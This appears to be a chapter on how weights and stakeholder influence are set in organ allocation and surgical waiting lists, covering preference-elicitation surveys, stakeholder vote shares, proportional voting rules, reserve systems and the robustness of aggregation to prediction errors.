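After the discussion, the committee's weights were further from the community's overall. The gaps between them added up to 26 percentage points in the committee's October results and 38 in its final ones. The committee moved toward the community on survival, but away from it on urgency, children, living donors and placement.

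The weights then changed again as a result of simulations. The committee asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes data for the network, to test four variants. Two kept most of the committee's weights but divided the combined weight for urgency and survival differently, one 2:1 and the other 1:1. The third and fourth raised the weight for placement efficiency and candidate biology, respectively, to 40%, far above what the community or the committee had wanted. With 40% for placement efficiency, the adult in the earlier table would outscore the child, 56.0 points to 52.2.

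In *Changes in Lung Allocation*, Lease (2021), who chaired the committee, presented a later version of the score that gave 25% to survival on the waiting list and 25% to survival after transplant. The committee had originally preferred urgency by about three to one, so this even split was much closer to the community's answers. The new version also measured survival after transplant over five years instead of one. This change took account of a preference that participants could not express through the ratings alone. Several had asked for a longer period in their comments, and one wrote that "1-year survival is not long enough".

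In *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, Weimer (2025) argues that the weights became design features in machine learning optimization, rather than mainly statements of values. Designers varied them to find policies that were predicted to combine efficiency and equity well. If that is right, the final weights show which settings produced results the committee was willing to accept, not how much anyone thinks each attribute matters.

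Lungs are the furthest along. Hearts were still under review in 2026, and the current rules sort heart patients into six levels of urgency. For kidneys, the network held a community exercise with 431 participants from January to March 2022 (OPTN, 2022). Weimer's chapter, published in November 2025, discusses the kidney, pancreas and liver versions as proposals.

### Self-interest and other objections

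In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) object to this way of collecting judgments, first because participants have a stake in the result. A small rural transplant center gains if organs travel farther, while an urban center loses, so staff may answer a question about distance in their own center's favor. Patients and their families have reason to exaggerate the importance of attributes that would move them up the list. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that changing the voting rule would not remove every incentive to answer dishonestly.

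People can also act strategically when they choose the attributes. Centers will favor one-year or five-year survival depending on which makes their own results look better. One commenter in the lung consultation, who seems to have anticipated this kind of problem, proposed agreeing on the best model before anyone simulated its effects on particular regions and centers, "since that is where the push back comes from".

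Anagnostides and colleagues see a possible sign of trouble in a preliminary survey about hearts, in which prior living donors received a weight of 13.9%. They argue that the weight should be zero if the pool of patients is fixed, because moving a past donor up the list only moves someone else down. They add that a positive weight could increase the organ supply by encouraging donation.

The figure is weak evidence of self-interest. Someone with nothing to gain might also think past donors deserve priority, and a participant in the lung exercise gave this as an ethical reason. The lung results are also ambiguous. Staff of organ procurement organizations gave a high weight to placement, which would make their work easier, but they ranked living donors even higher. UNOS staff suggested that this reflected the procurement staff's experience with kidneys, where living donors already get priority.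 UNOS staff saw no regional pattern in the answers, though most groups were too small to divide by region.

There is better evidence that incentives affect how centers treat patients. In 2018, new heart rules gave fairly high priority to patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart. The share of transplant patients who had one beforehand rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some decisions to use the pump may have had good medical reasons, and Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may be correcting for a crude rule. A composite score would remove the sudden jumps between priority levels, but a center could still raise a patient's score by changing the treatment.

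Their second objection is that attributes are correlated, so people can't sensibly judge one with "all else being equal". In the lung exercise, for example, a child can gain points both for being a minor and for being short, since height is part of candidate biology. One participant noticed that helping patients who are hard to match could also help minors. Another compared the two attributes partly by guessing which patients would survive longer, though survival was supposed to be a separate attribute.

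The third objection is that the exercise confuses means with ends. People know whether they want fewer deaths on the waiting list, but they may have no idea what weight on urgency would achieve that. The comments on living donors mix predictions with moral views, and the survey turned both into a number between 1 and 9. One participant reasoned that if ten living donors added their organs to 100 from deceased donors, and one of the ten later needed a transplant, 109 other people would still get an organ instead of 100. Researchers could check that prediction about supply against data. Another participant objected on moral grounds that donating an organ shouldn't "buy" priority.

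In defense of the process, UNOS says it helps people separate clinical decisions from ethical ones and revisit the value judgments in the old policy. Valapour describes the composite score as modular, so the network can adjust a single weight as the lung transplant community's values change. Alcorn, who organized the exercises, says the network learned from each round and changed both the exercise and its role in making policy. He adds that early modeling predicted over a third fewer deaths on the waiting list and more efficient placement. If the prediction holds, it is a strong argument for the new policy, but it does not show that the survey measured the community's values correctly, because a committee could have found the same policy by simulation alone.

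Because the committee can depart from the results, nobody can dictate a weight by answering 9 to every question, so this freedom also protects against exaggerated answers. But the committee's members belong to the same transplant community and have their own interests. During the consultation, the network's Ethics Committee asked for more openness about how the weights were set and how the different groups reached consensus.

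### Asking about outcomes instead

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ends from means by asking people to choose between two sets of results for the whole heart transplant system. One set might have 9.7 life-years gained per donor heart and 53.5% of untransplanted patients surviving a year on the waiting list, and the other 10.4 life-years and 67.4%. Each set also included the share of patients who get a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the average distance a heart travels. Participants could choose either set or say the choice was too close to call.

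The method assumes that each person values a set of results by a weighted sum, so when someone prefers one set to another, the program can rule out any weights that favor the other. For up to 30 questions, the program takes weights near the center of those still possible and offers two sets that would score equally under them. Either answer then eliminates a large part of what remains. If this doesn't narrow the weights enough, a second phase draws samples from a fine grid of candidate weights, asks the participant questions that put each sample in order, and discards the candidates her answers rule out. Without this phase, the method couldn't guarantee finishing within a reasonable number of questions.

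Twenty-six people completed the survey, answering 17 to 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 gave up after an average of about eight questions. The researchers then tested each person's model on ten new pairs. The models predicted 75.8% of the answers correctly, or 80.0% excluding pairs that people found too close to call. The researchers also gave large language models the participants' earlier answers and written explanations. For the 13 people who had explained their choices, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language model 79.2%.

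Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights to get a single set for the group, and they call this only one of many possible methods. As with patient scores, the averaged weights rank policies by the participants' average utility. The researchers add in an appendix that if each person's estimated weights are within a certain distance of that person's true weights, the average estimate is within the same distance of the true average.

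Before averaging, the researchers normalized each person's weights so that their squares sum to 1, and they mention making the weights sum to 1 as an alternative. The choice affects how much influence each person has. For example, one person might care only about life-years and another equally about life-years and waiting-list survival. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average gives life-years 75% of the total weight. If the squares sum to 1, the second person has two weights of 0.71, for a total of 1.41 compared with the first person's 1, and the share for life-years falls to 71%. Under this second method, someone who values all six outcomes equally would have a total weight 2.4 times that of someone who cares about only one.

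The researchers next trained a neural network to choose recipients to maximize the averaged utility. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. The table compares its results with those of the current rules and of a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years. The last row gives each policy's utility divided by the highest utility possible if one knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive.

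| Outcome | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current rules | Largest gain first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on waiting list | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
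| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles per donor | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The comparison of 0.95 with 0.66 favors the trained policy because the score is the same utility that the policy learned to maximize, while doctors wrote the current rules with other aims in mind. The individual outcomes are more persuasive because the trained policy does at least as well as the current rules on everything except distance. Most people would probably prefer its results whatever exact weights they give the outcomes, provided the simulator estimates life-years correctly.

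The survey accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The simple policy is based on only one of the six outcomes, yet it achieves about 92% of the trained policy's gain in utility over the current rules. The trained policy's additional gain comes mostly from a higher transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities, with slightly fewer life-years.

The weights also come from 26 participants recruited through academic communities, 14 of whom had doctorates. This group may not represent patients or the country's large heart transplant centers, although the researchers note that there are about as many participants as centers. The participants also disagreed with one another. The weight on patients who are biologically hard to match had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so the average describes few participants well.

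People asked about outcomes still have an incentive to exaggerate. A center that wants hearts to stay nearby can overstate its concern about distance, which will still shift a mean of the responses. Individual patients may find it harder to work out which answers would help them, because a national survival rate is less directly linked to their own place in line.

Some moral views also don't fit the format. None of the six outcomes concerns children or prior living donors, so a person who thinks past donors have earned priority has no way to express this. The researchers could add a transplant rate for past donors, but someone who thinks an individual has a claim to priority may not be thinking about rates.

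The trained policy would also be harder to explain. A lung patient can look up the weights and check a composite score by hand, while a heart patient would have to accept a correction computed by a neural network. Anagnostides and colleagues reply to a similar worry by pointing to kidney exchanges, which adopted matching algorithms because they arrange better matches, even though clinicians can't follow the algorithms in detail.

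## Weighting stakeholders and sharing decisions among groups

The US transplant network got two sets of community weights from its lung exercise, one counting every participant equally and the other counting every group equally. Each method sets stakeholder weights, the shares of influence that a rule gives to people or to groups such as clinicians and patients. A hospital can't avoid setting stakeholder weights, because even counting each respondent once is a decision about who should have influence.

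### Arguments for equal and unequal votes

The best argument for equal votes is that nobody can show they are better than anyone else at answering the moral questions. A hospital that gives some people extra votes therefore has to rank members of its community as moral judges, and people will disagree about that ranking too. But equal votes let a large group with little at stake outvote a small group with a lot at stake. In a region with 1,000 dialysis patients and a million other people, those patients would have about 0.1% of the votes on who gets a kidney.

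Expertise is a good reason for extra weight when a question has a correct answer. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time about which of two patients would live longer with a transplant, laypeople are right 60% of the time, and everyone errs independently. The doctor names Patient A and five laypeople name Patient B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the doctor's opinion favors A by 9 to 1. Each layperson's opinion favors B by 1.5 to 1, which for five people multiplies to 7.6 to 1, so A is still more likely to be the right answer. A sixth layperson naming B would raise the laypeople's combined odds to 11.4 to 1, making B more likely. The most accurate rule weights each person by log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right, so the doctor here gets about 5.4 times the weight of a layperson.

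That calculation does not apply to questions of value. A kidney specialist may know how much sooner a transplant fails in a heavy drinker, but this doesn't make her a better judge of whether someone should lose their place in line because of past drinking. A hospital can ask experts for the forecasts and let a wider group decide how much weight each forecast gets.

Patients can claim extra weight because some of them will die if the rule goes against them, while most other voters will never notice which rule the hospital uses. If people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them, patients should have the largest say. But they would be judging their own cases, and their interests conflict. A high weight on waiting time helps someone who has been on dialysis for six years at the expense of someone who has just joined the list. Extra votes for patients as a group may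 mostly help the kinds of patients who are numerous or well organized.

Finally, taxpayers and members of insurance schemes can argue that they should decide what the service is for because they pay for it. But payment depends on income, and people who are too ill to work pay the least, so weighting votes by payment would reduce the influence of the people who most need care. In transplantation, organs are scarcer than money, and donors and their families supply them. A hospital that weighted votes by contribution would therefore also have to decide how much weight to give organ donation.

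### From group shares to personal weights

A hospital that accepts several of these arguments can fix a share for each group. If group g has share s and n of its members respond, each of them has a weight of

s ÷ n

and the total support for an option is each group's share times its level of support, added up over the groups.

Suppose 300 clinicians, 80 patients and 20 relatives of organ donors vote between two policies, A and B. The table compares each person's weight when all people count equally with their weight when all three groups count equally.

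| Group | Respondents | Support for A | Weight per person, equal persons | Weight per person, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 300 | 60% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Patients | 80 | 30% | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| Donor relatives | 20 | 30% | 0.25% | 1.67% |

If every person's vote has equal weight, A wins with (180 + 24 + 6) ÷ 400 = 52.5%. Weighting the groups equally reduces A's share to (60% + 30% + 30%) ÷ 3 = 40%, so A loses, and each relative counts 15 times as much as a clinician. A wins only if the clinicians have more than two-thirds of the total weight.

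When each person's vote carries a large weight, a few people can change the result. With equal weight for each group, the vote would be tied if six relatives switched from B to A, whereas it would take 90 clinicians switching to have the same effect. If the 20 relatives are an unusual sample of donor families, giving them a third of the vote magnifies the sampling error.

The result also depends on how the hospital divides people into groups. It could reasonably list surgeons, physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers separately because they do different jobs. If support for A is 60% in each of these five groups, weighting all seven groups equally gives A (5 × 60% + 2 × 30%) ÷ 7, or 51%, and A wins again. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral until people have agreed on the list of groups.

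### Open surveys

Many hospitals would start with a survey that anyone can answer and count each answer once. Each group's weight then depends on how many of its members respond, so in the example A could lose without anyone changing their mind. If only 150 clinicians had responded and 60% of them had still supported A, its total would have fallen to 48%. If all 300 had responded but a patient charity had sent the link to its members and brought in 80 more patients with the same views as the first 80, A would have had 49%.

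Fixed group shares remove this effect between groups but not within them. If the patients who answer are mostly those well enough to sit at a computer, changing the patients' share won't recover the views of the rest. A hospital can reduce this problem by inviting people at random and following up with those who don't reply. It can also use its records on age, diagnosis and treatment to identify which kinds of patients are underrepresented and give their answers more weight, but this works only if the patients who answered think like similar patients who didn't.

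### Stakeholder votes at a food charity

The most complete example of openly chosen weights comes from outside medicine. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, more than 100 times on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organizations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity faced a moral question similar to one in transplant systems, because sending food to needier places could mean longer drives.

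The researchers built a virtual democracy with the charity's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other features, and a computer fitted a model to each person's answers. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule. Those who did both then looked at graphs of the two models and at cases where the models gave different results, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One of the five kept his rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers on new pairs, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

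For each donation, every model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers asked participants whether everyone should count equally, and all but one said influence should depend on a person's role. The researchers averaged the shares participants proposed for each group and divided each group's votes evenly among its models.

| Group | Models | Group's votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
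|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

A staff member's model has more than eight times the weight of a donor's. When all three staff models rank one of two recipients higher, the votes of any two recipient organizations' models are enough to give that recipient a majority. With equal votes, the staff would have 13% of the total instead of 46%.

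These shares don't look like the result of self-interest. Although there were only three staff, 13 of the 15 participants gave them the largest share because they knew the whole operation. Fourteen put the donors last or tied for last, and the donors agreed, since they have no part once the food leaves their doors. This counts against the idea that people who supply a resource will expect to control it, though surplus groceries are a much smaller gift than a relative's kidney. The procedure is also partly circular, because the researchers set the unequal votes by averaging everyone's proposals, which gave each participant an equal vote on the weights.

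*WeBuildAI* includes a simulation on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The table compares the combined models' choices with those staff had made.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
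| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread donations more evenly than staff did and sent more to poor areas, with slightly shorter trips. Choosing recipients purely at random spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favor poorer areas. These results are good for the system as a whole, but they are not evidence for the particular weights, because the researchers did not run the same simulation with equal votes. The simulation also applied only some of the practical constraints that staff faced, which may explain part of the staff's apparent disadvantage.

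Participants could see how each group had ranked a recommendation, and a staff member still made the final choice from a list of 12. Every participant said that the inclusive process made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most. A hospital that publishes each group's views should expect some similar reactions.

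The people who eat the food, whose position is like that of patients in a hospital, had no votes. The researchers left them out because most don't know where the food comes from and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke on their behalf. These staff and the volunteers and donors who took part had all answered an email from the charity, and all but one person in the study were white. Lee and colleagues said they would next recruit minority participants directly.

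*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools, argues that collecting and combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Someone with a large share of the votes at the food charity could use them only to rank the recipients the system offered, not to ask for more drivers. Similarly, a patient with a vote on kidney priorities can't use it to demand more dialysis places.

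### Points systems for elective surgery

Hospitals were using scoring formulas for elective surgery long before they had individual models. *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring* lists projects in Canada, Italy, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom, and says the usual method is to choose clinical factors and set their weights in consultation with clinicians. In practice, this gives clinicians nearly all the stakeholder weight, though few of the project teams describe it that way.

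New Zealand developed clinical priority assessment criteria for several kinds of elective surgery as part of an appointment system meant to make access fairer, give patients clear answers and match the likely benefits of surgery to the money available. *A systematic review of patient prioritization tools in non-emergency healthcare services* found little detail about how the developers arrived at the criteria, and noted that the system ran into difficulties when hospitals introduced it. *Prioritisation of patients on waiting lists for hip and knee arthroplasties* (Allepuz, Espallargues and colleagues, 2008) reported that patients and the public had little or no direct input into most such systems, including New Zealand's.

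Catalonia's health technology agency deliberately consulted more widely, bringing in four groups: the general public, patients and their relatives, consultants, and allied professionals such as nurses and physiotherapists. For joint replacement, 36 people in focus groups chose the criteria, and 860 people from the four groups helped set the points, as Sampietro-Colom, Espallargues and colleagues (2008) report in *Wide Social Participation in Prioritizing Patients on Waiting Lists for Joint Replacement*. Participants ranked descriptions of imaginary patients by priority. The analysts fitted a rank-ordered logit model, which treats each ranking as a series of choices in which the participant picks the highest-priority patient, then the highest-priority patient of those left, and so on. The fitted weights became points on a scale from 0 to 100. The agency also made a scale for cataract surgery.

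| Criterion | Most points, hip or knee replacement | Most points, cataract surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the disease | 18 | 45 |
| Pain | 33 | – |
| Difficulty with daily activities | 20 | 15 |
| Limited ability to work | 10 | 14 |
| Nobody to look after the patient | 9 | 11 |
| Patient cares for someone else | 6 | 8 |
| Probability of recovery | 4 | 7 |

The three social criteria (work, having nobody to help, and caring for someone else) can add up to 25 points for a joint replacement and 33 for a cataract operation. Suppose one patient has severe joint disease, is in severe pain and can't do most daily activities, and so scores 18 + 33 + 20 = 71 points. A second patient has equally severe disease but only moderate pain and great difficulty with daily activities, and scores 45. If her condition limits her work and she looks after a disabled husband with nobody to look after her,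 she gets another 25 points and reaches 70. Without the social criteria, the two patients would be 26 points apart.

Allepuz and colleagues tested both scales on 2,618 patients in ten Spanish hospitals. Doctors first marked each patient's priority on a line from 0 to 10, then scored the patient on the scale. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.64 for joints and 0.65 for cataracts. On both scales, the scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with patients' own reports of the difficulty their condition caused. Allepuz and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't match doctors' opinions more closely because they also reflect the views of the other groups.

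If points reflect the values of the people who set them, systems built mainly by clinicians should match doctors' opinions better. Allepuz and colleagues report mixed results. Canada's joint score correlated more strongly with specialists' opinions (0.79), but its cataract score correlated equally (0.65) and New Zealand's cataract score less strongly (0.41). These differences may have as much to do with how consistently doctors mark their opinions on a line as with whose values the points represent. When different doctors scored the same imaginary patients, their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the standard that Allepuz and colleagues used, this is adequate for comparing groups of patients but not for comparing individuals, which is what a waiting list does.

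Researchers have found it hard to establish how far groups differ about priorities for surgery. In *Prioritising patients on surgical waiting lists*, a Dutch study of patients, laypeople and three kinds of doctor, Oudhoff, Timmermans and colleagues (2007) began by noting that it was unclear whether these groups' opinions differed. *Stakeholder prioritization preferences for individuals awaiting hip and knee arthroplasty* (PATHWAY, 2025) describes a British project in which 16 patients and 27 surgeons proposed and rated criteria over three rounds. They rated pain highest, and a final meeting kept seven criteria, including mental wellbeing and inability to work or care for others. The researchers then asked only surgeons to choose between imaginary patients, because surgeons were used to setting priorities and could interpret X-ray findings. The 73 surgeons gave the most weight to X-ray evidence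 that a delay was likely to cause harm (3.36), followed closely by severe pain (3.23). Neither mental wellbeing (0.06) nor inability to work or care (0.50) had a statistically significant effect on their choices.

Patients therefore helped to choose the criteria but not to set the weights, and two of the criteria they had helped to choose had almost no influence. Surgeons may still care about these two criteria. The standard error for work and caring was 0.66, so a sample this small could easily have missed a substantial effect. There were also more surgeons than patients in the earlier rounds, and people may rate a criterion as important in the abstract without letting it decide a case. One of the staff at the food charity similarly favored equality when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared pairs.

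At the opposite extreme, *Societal preferences for prioritizing patients* describes a choice experiment with 1,046 members of the Dutch public about scarce surgical capacity. Both studies gave one group all the weight by sampling only that group.

Consulting widely on a priority system does not guarantee that hospitals will use it. *Impact of a prioritization system for patients on waiting list*, the Catalan agency's later evaluation of hospital records from 2003 to 2009, concluded that hospitals had not implemented the system. They complied with it to a notable degree for hip and knee replacements, but patients still had surgery in much the same order as they had joined the list. In some centers, the priority score correlated moderately with the wait. *Developing a universal tool for the prioritization of patients* described a later Spanish-led design for all elective surgery, which gave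 social role 22% of the weight and clinical need most of the rest. Its developers wrote that success would depend very much on how hospitals put it into practice.

### Taking turns over a series of cases

When each group has a fixed share of the weight, the groups' views are combined separately for each case, and a group with 30% of the weight can lose every time. Averaging the weights doesn't fix this, because a minority still wins less than its share of disputes. Another approach is to divide the decisions among the groups. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules that keep track of who has won so far. In each case, everyone says which options they approve, and the rule aims to be fair over the whole series of cases. If 51% of voters always agree with one another, ordinary voting gives them every decision, while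 a proportional rule gives them about half.

One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, builds on ideas that the mathematician Edvard Phragmén published in 1894. It works as if all voters received virtual money at the same steady rate and could spend it only on options they approve. Each decision costs 1 unit, and the rule picks the option whose supporters can first afford it together. Suppose seven members of a panel always want to treat the most urgent patient, and three always want to treat the patient who would benefit most. The table shows how much each member must have received in total, including money already spent, before each side can pay for the next decision.

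| Case | Allowance at which the seven can pay | Allowance at which the three can pay | Patient chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Most urgent |
| 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Most urgent |
| 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Largest benefit |
| 4 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Most urgent |
| 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Most urgent |
| 6 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Largest benefit |

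After ten cases, the group of seven people has decided seven cases and the group of three has decided the other three. A hospital could combine this with stakeholder weights by giving members of some groups a larger allowance.

Real groups agree on some cases and not on others. Sequential Phragmén allows for this and does not need a list of groups in advance. If a set of voters makes up a share α of the total and its members all approve a common option in a share β of the cases, the set must get at least α × β of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number. For example, 30% of voters who agree on half of 100 cases must get at least 15 decisions. This standard is weak because a decision counts for the set if even one member approves it, so each of the 15 decisions could please a different member. A stricter standard requires at least one member to approve all 15. Chandak and colleagues compare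 three rules by these standards.

| Rule | What it must know before deciding a case | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | The votes so far | The weaker standard, even for voters who agree on only some cases |
| Method of Equal Shares | Also the total number of cases | The stricter standard, but only for voters who agree on every case |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Every case and every vote | The stricter standard, even for voters who agree on only some cases |

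Proportional Approval Voting achieves the most of the three methods by counting a voter's first approved decision as 1 point, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and choosing the series of decisions with the highest total. A transplant center can't use it because the center doesn't know which organs and patients will arrive. The center also doesn't know how many will arrive, so Sequential Phragmén is the realistic choice. Committees that settle a whole package of policies at once could use the other two methods.

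Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars. Each visitor had given too few answers to train an accurate individual model, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. They then simulated votes on 100 dilemmas with 100 options each, in which each country approved the option its model scored highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from every country. This model chose the same option as ordinary approval voting, which picks the most widely approved option, in 84% of the dilemmas. Five proportional rules, including the three in the table, spread satisfaction much more evenly and raised it among the least satisfied quarter of countries.

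The test shows that pooling equal amounts of data from every group does not give the groups proportional influence. It probably overstates how much the choice of rule would matter in ordinary cases, because the researchers picked options on which the countries strongly disagreed. When they drew options at random, the countries mostly agreed. The country models also give the smallest country as many votes as the largest, a weighting that few people would defend for a hospital.

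Taking turns need not lower average satisfaction much. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from US elections in 15 counties, where each voter voted on many offices and local questions. Proportional Approval Voting distributed satisfaction more equally than the method actually used, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

Taking turns has a serious drawback for patients, though, because their treatment can depend on when their case arrives. In the panel of ten, the third case goes to the patient who would benefit most only because the majority won the first two. An identical pair of patients arriving one case earlier would have had the opposite result. The patient who lost might reasonably object that her treatment shouldn't depend on whether the panel's minority was due a decision. The rules also count every decision as one win, so a group could use up its allowance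 on minor cases and have nothing left for one it cares about deeply. Chandak and colleagues suggest allowing voters to weight issues by importance. They also note that no proportional rule can remove every incentive for voters to misreport their views, and that the order of cases can affect the results when a rule decides them one by one. Taking turns therefore seems better suited to choosing among policies, such as which criteria to review each year, than to choosing among patients.

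### Reserved places for patients

In a reserve system, the hospital or health authority divides the resource rather than the votes. It splits its supply into categories, each with its own number of units and order of priority. The economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez proposed such systems for ventilators, vaccines and antiviral drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, most intensive-care beds could go to the patients most likely to survive, some to health workers and some to patients from poor neighborhoods. The hospital can then apply different moral views to different beds, and nobody has to decide how much a health worker's job should count against another patient's chance of survival.

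The number of places reserved for a category does not fully determine how much that category benefits. Suppose a hospital has six beds, reserves two for patients from poor neighborhoods, and ranks all patients by chance of survival. The patients from poor neighborhoods rank 2nd, 4th, 7th and 8th.

| Which beds the hospital fills first | Patients who get open beds | Patients who get reserved beds | Beds for poor neighborhoods |
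|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved beds | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| Open beds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 4 |

Filling the reserved beds last doubles the number of beds for poor neighborhoods, while filling them first changes nothing, because they go to two patients who would have had beds anyway. Pathak and colleagues drew attention to this effect, which a hospital could easily miss by treating the order as an administrative detail. A hospital also has to decide what to do with a reserved bed that no eligible patient needs, and would normally open it to everyone else.

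Extra points in a scoring formula can also help a category of patients, but they don't guarantee a number of places. Adding 20 points for living in a poor neighborhood might lift two patients into the top six this month but none next month, if the other patients are sicker then. A reserve provides a predictable minimum, but it sometimes passes over a patient with a stronger claim under the main ranking.

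A reserve is easy to confuse with a stakeholder weight because both give a group a "share". A stakeholder weight is a share of the votes on the rules, so giving donor relatives a third of the votes does not move any of them closer to a kidney. A reserve is a share of the kidneys themselves, and setting aside a third for past donors would move them closer to one even if none of them had voted. The two also need different justifications. A nurse's knowledge of intensive care may be a reason to give her more say in the rules, but reserving a bed for her requires a reason to treat her ahead of another patient, such as her ability to return to work and save others.

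People also don't always use their votes to help their own group. The models of the food charity's volunteers varied, and some gave a recipient's needs as much weight as travel time, although staff had assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives. A hospital that wants certain patients to receive more care can't rely on giving them more votes, and even if it reserves beds for them, it still has to ask what they think.

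## How errors in predicted judgments affect the group ranking

So far, we have mostly assumed that we know how each person ranks the patients. A virtual democracy only predicts these rankings, and some predictions will be wrong. Whether these errors change the group ranking depends partly on how many there are, but often more on whether they take more votes from one patient than from another.

### Even and uneven errors

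Suppose 55 of 100 people would give a kidney to Patient A and 45 to Patient B, and that the individual models predict each person correctly 80% of the time. On average, the models give A 44 votes from A's supporters and 9 mistaken votes from B's, so the expected split is 53 to 47. A's lead shrinks because the larger side loses more votes to errors. If the errors are independent, B will come out ahead about one time in five. With 1,000 people split in the same proportions, this happens less than 1% of the time.

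If the models mispredict 20% of A's supporters but only 5% of B's, A keeps 44 votes and gains 2.25 from B, so B wins.

| Errors on A's supporters | Errors on B's supporters | People predicted correctly | Expected split (true split 55–45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 53–47 |
| 20% | 5% | 87% | 46–54 |

The models in the bottom row are more accurate, but they get the group's choice wrong. Adding people makes the wrong result more certain. A hospital should therefore ask for the error rate on each side of a disagreement. We cannot tell from the heart study's 75.8% accuracy, for example, whether a vote among its models would have matched a vote among its participants.

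### Which rules withstand prediction errors

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for aggregation rules likely to give the same ranking from predictions as from people's true rankings. They were working on the food charity's system, whose models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

They assumed that each person has a true ranking and that the prediction is a random ranking centered on it. In this model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to

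φ^d

where d is the number of pairs of patients that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is between 0 (perfect prediction) and 1 (pure chance). If φ is 0.25 and someone's true ranking is A, B, C, the prediction is exactly right 61% of the time and completely reversed 1% of the time. It puts neighbors such as A and B in the right order 80% of the time, and A and C 91% of the time. Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to people who are all guessing at one correct ranking. Here, people can have different values, and only the predictions contain errors.

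An example with φ = 0.25 shows how the rules differ. Of 100 people, 55 rank the patients A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| | True rankings | Expected from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 55–45 | 59–41 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 80–20 |
| Order by pairwise majority | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Borda points for A, B and C | 110, 145, 45 | 107, 132, 61 |
| Order by Borda count | B, A, C | B, A, C |

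The pairwise majority winner changes because the models' errors are uneven. The models swap A and B for 20% of A's supporters, because those supporters rank B just below A, but for only 9% of B's supporters, because they rank A last.

Kahng and colleagues proved that a profile like this, possibly with large majorities, exists for any level of noise and any list of three or more patients. With enough people, the predictions will almost certainly give a different ranking. This applies to every rule that follows the pairwise majorities when they contain no cycle, including Copeland and Kemeny. Better predictions reduce the danger but don't remove it. In the example, errors can reverse majorities of up to 58% when predictions are 80% accurate on neighbors, and majorities of up to 54% when they are 91% accurate.

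The Borda count is more stable because it uses each patient's position in the whole ranking. Most errors move a patient by only a place or two, so the average position changes little. Kahng and colleagues proved that if two patients' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that predictions will reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of people grows. They expect the proof to extend to other rules that award points by position, if every position earns more points than the one below it.

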